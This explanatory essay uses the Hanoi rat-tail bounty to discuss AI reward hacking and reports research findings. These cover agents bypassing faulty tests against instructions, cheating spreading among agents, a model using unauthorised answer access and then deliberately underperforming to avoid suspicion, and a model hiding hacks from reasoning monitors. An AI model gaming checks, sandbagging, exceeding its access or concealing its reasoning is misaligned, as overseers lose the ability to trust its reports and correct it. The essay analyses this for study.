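Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, calls Hanoi a well-known example of Goodhart's law and cites Vann's 2003 article. Aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, means getting it to act in line with human interests. In Worley's version, the catchers cut off rats' tails and let the animals go to breed more rats with saleable tails. He leaves out the smuggling and the rat farms, though a health official saw rat farming in Hanoi. His next sentence describes people in India farming cobras, for which nobody has found evidence.

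Worley uses the story in a larger argument that combines Goodhart's law with the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the best-looking option to disappoint because its value has often been overestimated. He argues that anyone who selects an AI because it appears aligned will tend to get one that is less aligned than it appears. He concludes that adjusting an AI's algorithms and watching its behaviour will not be enough, and that researchers should plan for conscious AI, whose values they could also address by philosophical methods. Hanoi is a poor illustration of the optimizer's curse, which is a regressional failure and can occur without anyone cheating. In Hanoi, the tail count was misleading because people changed their behaviour to earn money.

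Sergey Nikolenko had a better reason for choosing Hanoi, which he gives in *AI Safety II*, a long Synthesis AI blog post on Goodhart's law. He tells the cobra story, says it seems to be an exaggeration, and wonders why people keep repeating it when equally good stories "certainly happened". He notes that even a short course by the AI company DeepMind uses the cobras, though as a fable. He mentions the released rats in Hanoi but not the farms or imports. He also describes a city "full of tailless rats", which goes beyond the evidence, since the reports mention only some in or near Hanoi. He classes the episode as an adversarial failure, which he considers the core of how Goodhart's law operates in reinforcement learning, or training with rewards.

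In an online discussion of AI systems behaving badly, the Hanoi story appears only as an aside. One participant told the cobra story and added in brackets that, according to Wikipedia, it was not well documented, but a similar one about rats in Hanoi was. Another described a government that scored building tenders on price and on the penalty each firm offered to pay for finishing late. The penalty counted six times as much as the price, so a firm could promise a huge penalty, charge an outrageous price and still win. This participant argued that people who care only about the money behave just like the AI.

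None of the three mentions Hanoi's rat farms, the best-documented trick. The omission matters because releasing rats and farming them correspond to different AI failures.

### The tricks and their AI counterparts

A tail cut from a living rat is false proof that a rat has been killed. AI systems can fake proof in a similar way when programmers check code by running tests on it, by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to get past the faulty test, but 7 per cent of agents running OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna and working alone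 did so.

Imported rats really were killed, but killing them did nothing for Hanoi. The nearest AI equivalent is copying correct answers from an answer key. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

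A rat farmer adds to the problem in order to be paid for removing it. The usual AI example is a thought experiment from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make messes to clean. The paper expected reward hacking to become more common as AI systems and their environments grew more complex. That forecast has held up well for AI systems that fake proof of their work, but the cleaning robot remains hypothetical.

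A more recent experiment tested whether training leads a model to exploit badly written rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32, they took real regulations or contracts whose loopholes had later been closed and removed the fixes. They invented another 20, then made the last 20 by rewriting the invented ones as rules of fictional worlds. A language model, which was not told to look for loopholes, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan. A second model simulated the plan's results and scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of plan more likely. Each time a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

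On the real rules, the trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the known loopholes, and 91 per cent of its strategies matched a known one. One environment rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The model suggested buying a ticket for a longer journey and getting off at the stopover, with only hand luggage and no frequent-flyer account linked to the booking. When penalties were raised as much as twentyfold, the model took longer to find its first loophole but found about as many. The added rules often blocked only the wording of a trick, so the trick still worked. Hong Kong's officials had a similar experience with the address labels on their rats.

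Training contributed less to the result than the paper's title suggests. When Liu and colleagues drew the same number of plans from the untrained model, it found 54 per cent of the real loopholes. In the fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, by 61 per cent to 52. Some of the real loopholes are well known, so the model may have encountered descriptions of them before the experiment.

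Like every trick in Hanoi, the airline plan takes advantage of rules that reward something other than what their authors wanted. It is not a rat farm either, because a traveller who gets off early has not created a problem that the airline will pay him to solve.

### Why a count cannot expose bad tails

For about three months, Hanoi's officials took the number of tails as a sign that the bounty was working. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that in a comparable situation in AI training, no analysis of the corresponding count could show that such a belief was wrong.

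RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each of a model's answers. Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50 to 80 per cent while q rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the checker reports great progress, but correct answers have fallen from 45 to 40 per cent. In general they become rarer whenever

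p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises).

Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, which would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Everything else in the training record, including the model's internal numbers, would also be the same, so a monitor with access only to this record can't distinguish honest success from hacking. An audit can, because it establishes whether particular accepted answers are correct. In a test on a language model, the researchers used audits to reverse a decline in correctness that ordinary training had caused.

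A farmed tail and a sewer rat's tail likewise each add one to the day's total. The health official who found people raising rats was, in effect, an auditor. But the proof allows any accepted answer to be wrong, however unlikely that is, whereas people in Hanoi knew something about rats, and an official might have become suspicious of an implausible total from the figure alone.

### Copying and concealment

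Vaid mainly wanted to know whether cheating spreads. Agents in teams shared a file of one another's code, usually with labels showing which submissions had been accepted. The figures given here come from several of the study's 17 experiments, which together involved 20,111 agents and six models.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
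| An empty file and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |

In networks of 256 agents without such labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

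Rat farming may have spread around Hanoi in a similar way. A neighbour who was paid for farmed tails would have shown others how the trick worked and that the government would pay. Officials found more farms after the first, but nobody knows whether the farmers had copied one another.

But the agents in these experiments had nothing to gain, because they used finished models that were no longer learning from rewards. A third of them still cheated after seeing a cheat that had failed, whereas a villager would have had little reason to copy a neighbour whose tails the clerk had refused. The agents were also breaking an explicit rule, and they had no honest way to pass the faulty test, while an honest catcher in Hanoi could still earn his cent.

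Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, or hacks. Google found that penalising hacks in this reasoning can lead a model to conceal them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking appeared 61 per cent less often, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning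 hacks about as often as before.

If those signs are a fair count of the hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks rose about fourfold (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2), while the number the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The penalty had made the written reasoning less useful for catching hacks.

The accidental penalty resembles the bounty because Hanoi paid for tails as a sign that rats were dead, and Google's training run penalised a sign that the model was hacking. The rat farmers also worked out of sight, but they could choose to hide, whereas training would make incriminating words rarer even if the model was not trying to avoid detection.

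### Does a trained system want its reward?

The people of Hanoi already wanted money before the bounty, and they knew that officials wanted fewer rats. In Vann's reading, they were also resisting colonial rule. The bounty gave them a new way to pursue aims they already had, whereas the reward in AI training helps to shape the system's aims.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that many people wrongly expect a trained system to seek reward for its own sake. In his account, reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The processes that guided the robot were about rubbish and bins, so those get stronger. Thoughts about the button get stronger only if the robot already has them and they are helping to guide its actions. The robot may later understand what the button does and still not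 want to press it.

A common reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward, such as getting rubbish into bins. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures whose goal is genetic fitness.

On this view, a trained system resembles a man who has never heard of the bounty, but whose habit of cutting off tails somehow gets stronger with each payment. If the government began paying for carcasses instead, a bounty hunter would switch the next day, but this man would keep cutting off tails until further payments changed his habit.

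Turner limited his claim to particular training methods, but some people still disagreed. According to a forum post titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner has since conceded that language models learn about reward from text before this training begins, so the training may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step to alter its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He argues that most observed reward hacking is specification gaming, which doesn't show that a system wants reward.

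Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more directly whether models do what they expect to be rewarded. When the grader, the process that scores a model's answers, rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that follows its grader looks just like one that follows its developers' intentions. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

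The researchers did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively. Later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more closely on trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the trend varied between tests.

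A bounty hunter behaves the same way, bringing whatever he thinks the clerk will pay for. The result does not refute Turner, because the model completed the task by breaking the promise and never had to choose between the task and the reward. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim.

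That distinction matters less for the comparison with Hanoi, because a rat farmer presumably wanted his cent for what it would buy. Like the late version of o3, he acted according to what he thought would be rewarded. The late version's written reasoning often showed that it understood the conflict, so understanding what the people in charge want does not clearly separate the residents from the model. The comparison with bounty hunters therefore fits a heavily trained language model better than Turner's robot. The evidence comes from coding tasks and from a model without the safety training that developers normally add.

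### Were the residents cheats?

The comparison puts AI developers in the place of the colonial government and AI systems in the place of the Vietnamese. A reader can easily take the officials' side without noticing. Even the term "reward hacking" implies that the designers' wishes are the standard. That is reasonable for a machine that a company built for a purpose, but the people of Hanoi were not created to serve the French, and they owed much less to the plans of a government that had taken their city by force.

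"Cheating" still fairly describes some of what the residents did, because someone who hands in a farmed tail lets the clerk believe there is one fewer rat in the city. It is less fair as a moral verdict. The government asked for tails and got them, and the residents could reasonably think that the hunt mainly benefited the French, whose toilets the rats were climbing out of. But plague killed Vietnamese people too, and if infected rats had escaped from a farm, they would have endangered the farmer's neighbours before anyone in the French Quarter. "Gaming the bounty" describes the same conduct without settling who was in the right.

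Liu and colleagues focus instead on whoever sets the rewards. They open their paper with a line from the Chinese philosopher Mengzi about a man who stabs someone and blames the weapon, and conclude that people should not blame a model alone for what its training produced. By the same reasoning, much of the blame in Hanoi belongs to the officials who chose to pay for tails. But unlike a weapon, the residents could see what the French wanted and decide for themselves whether to help.
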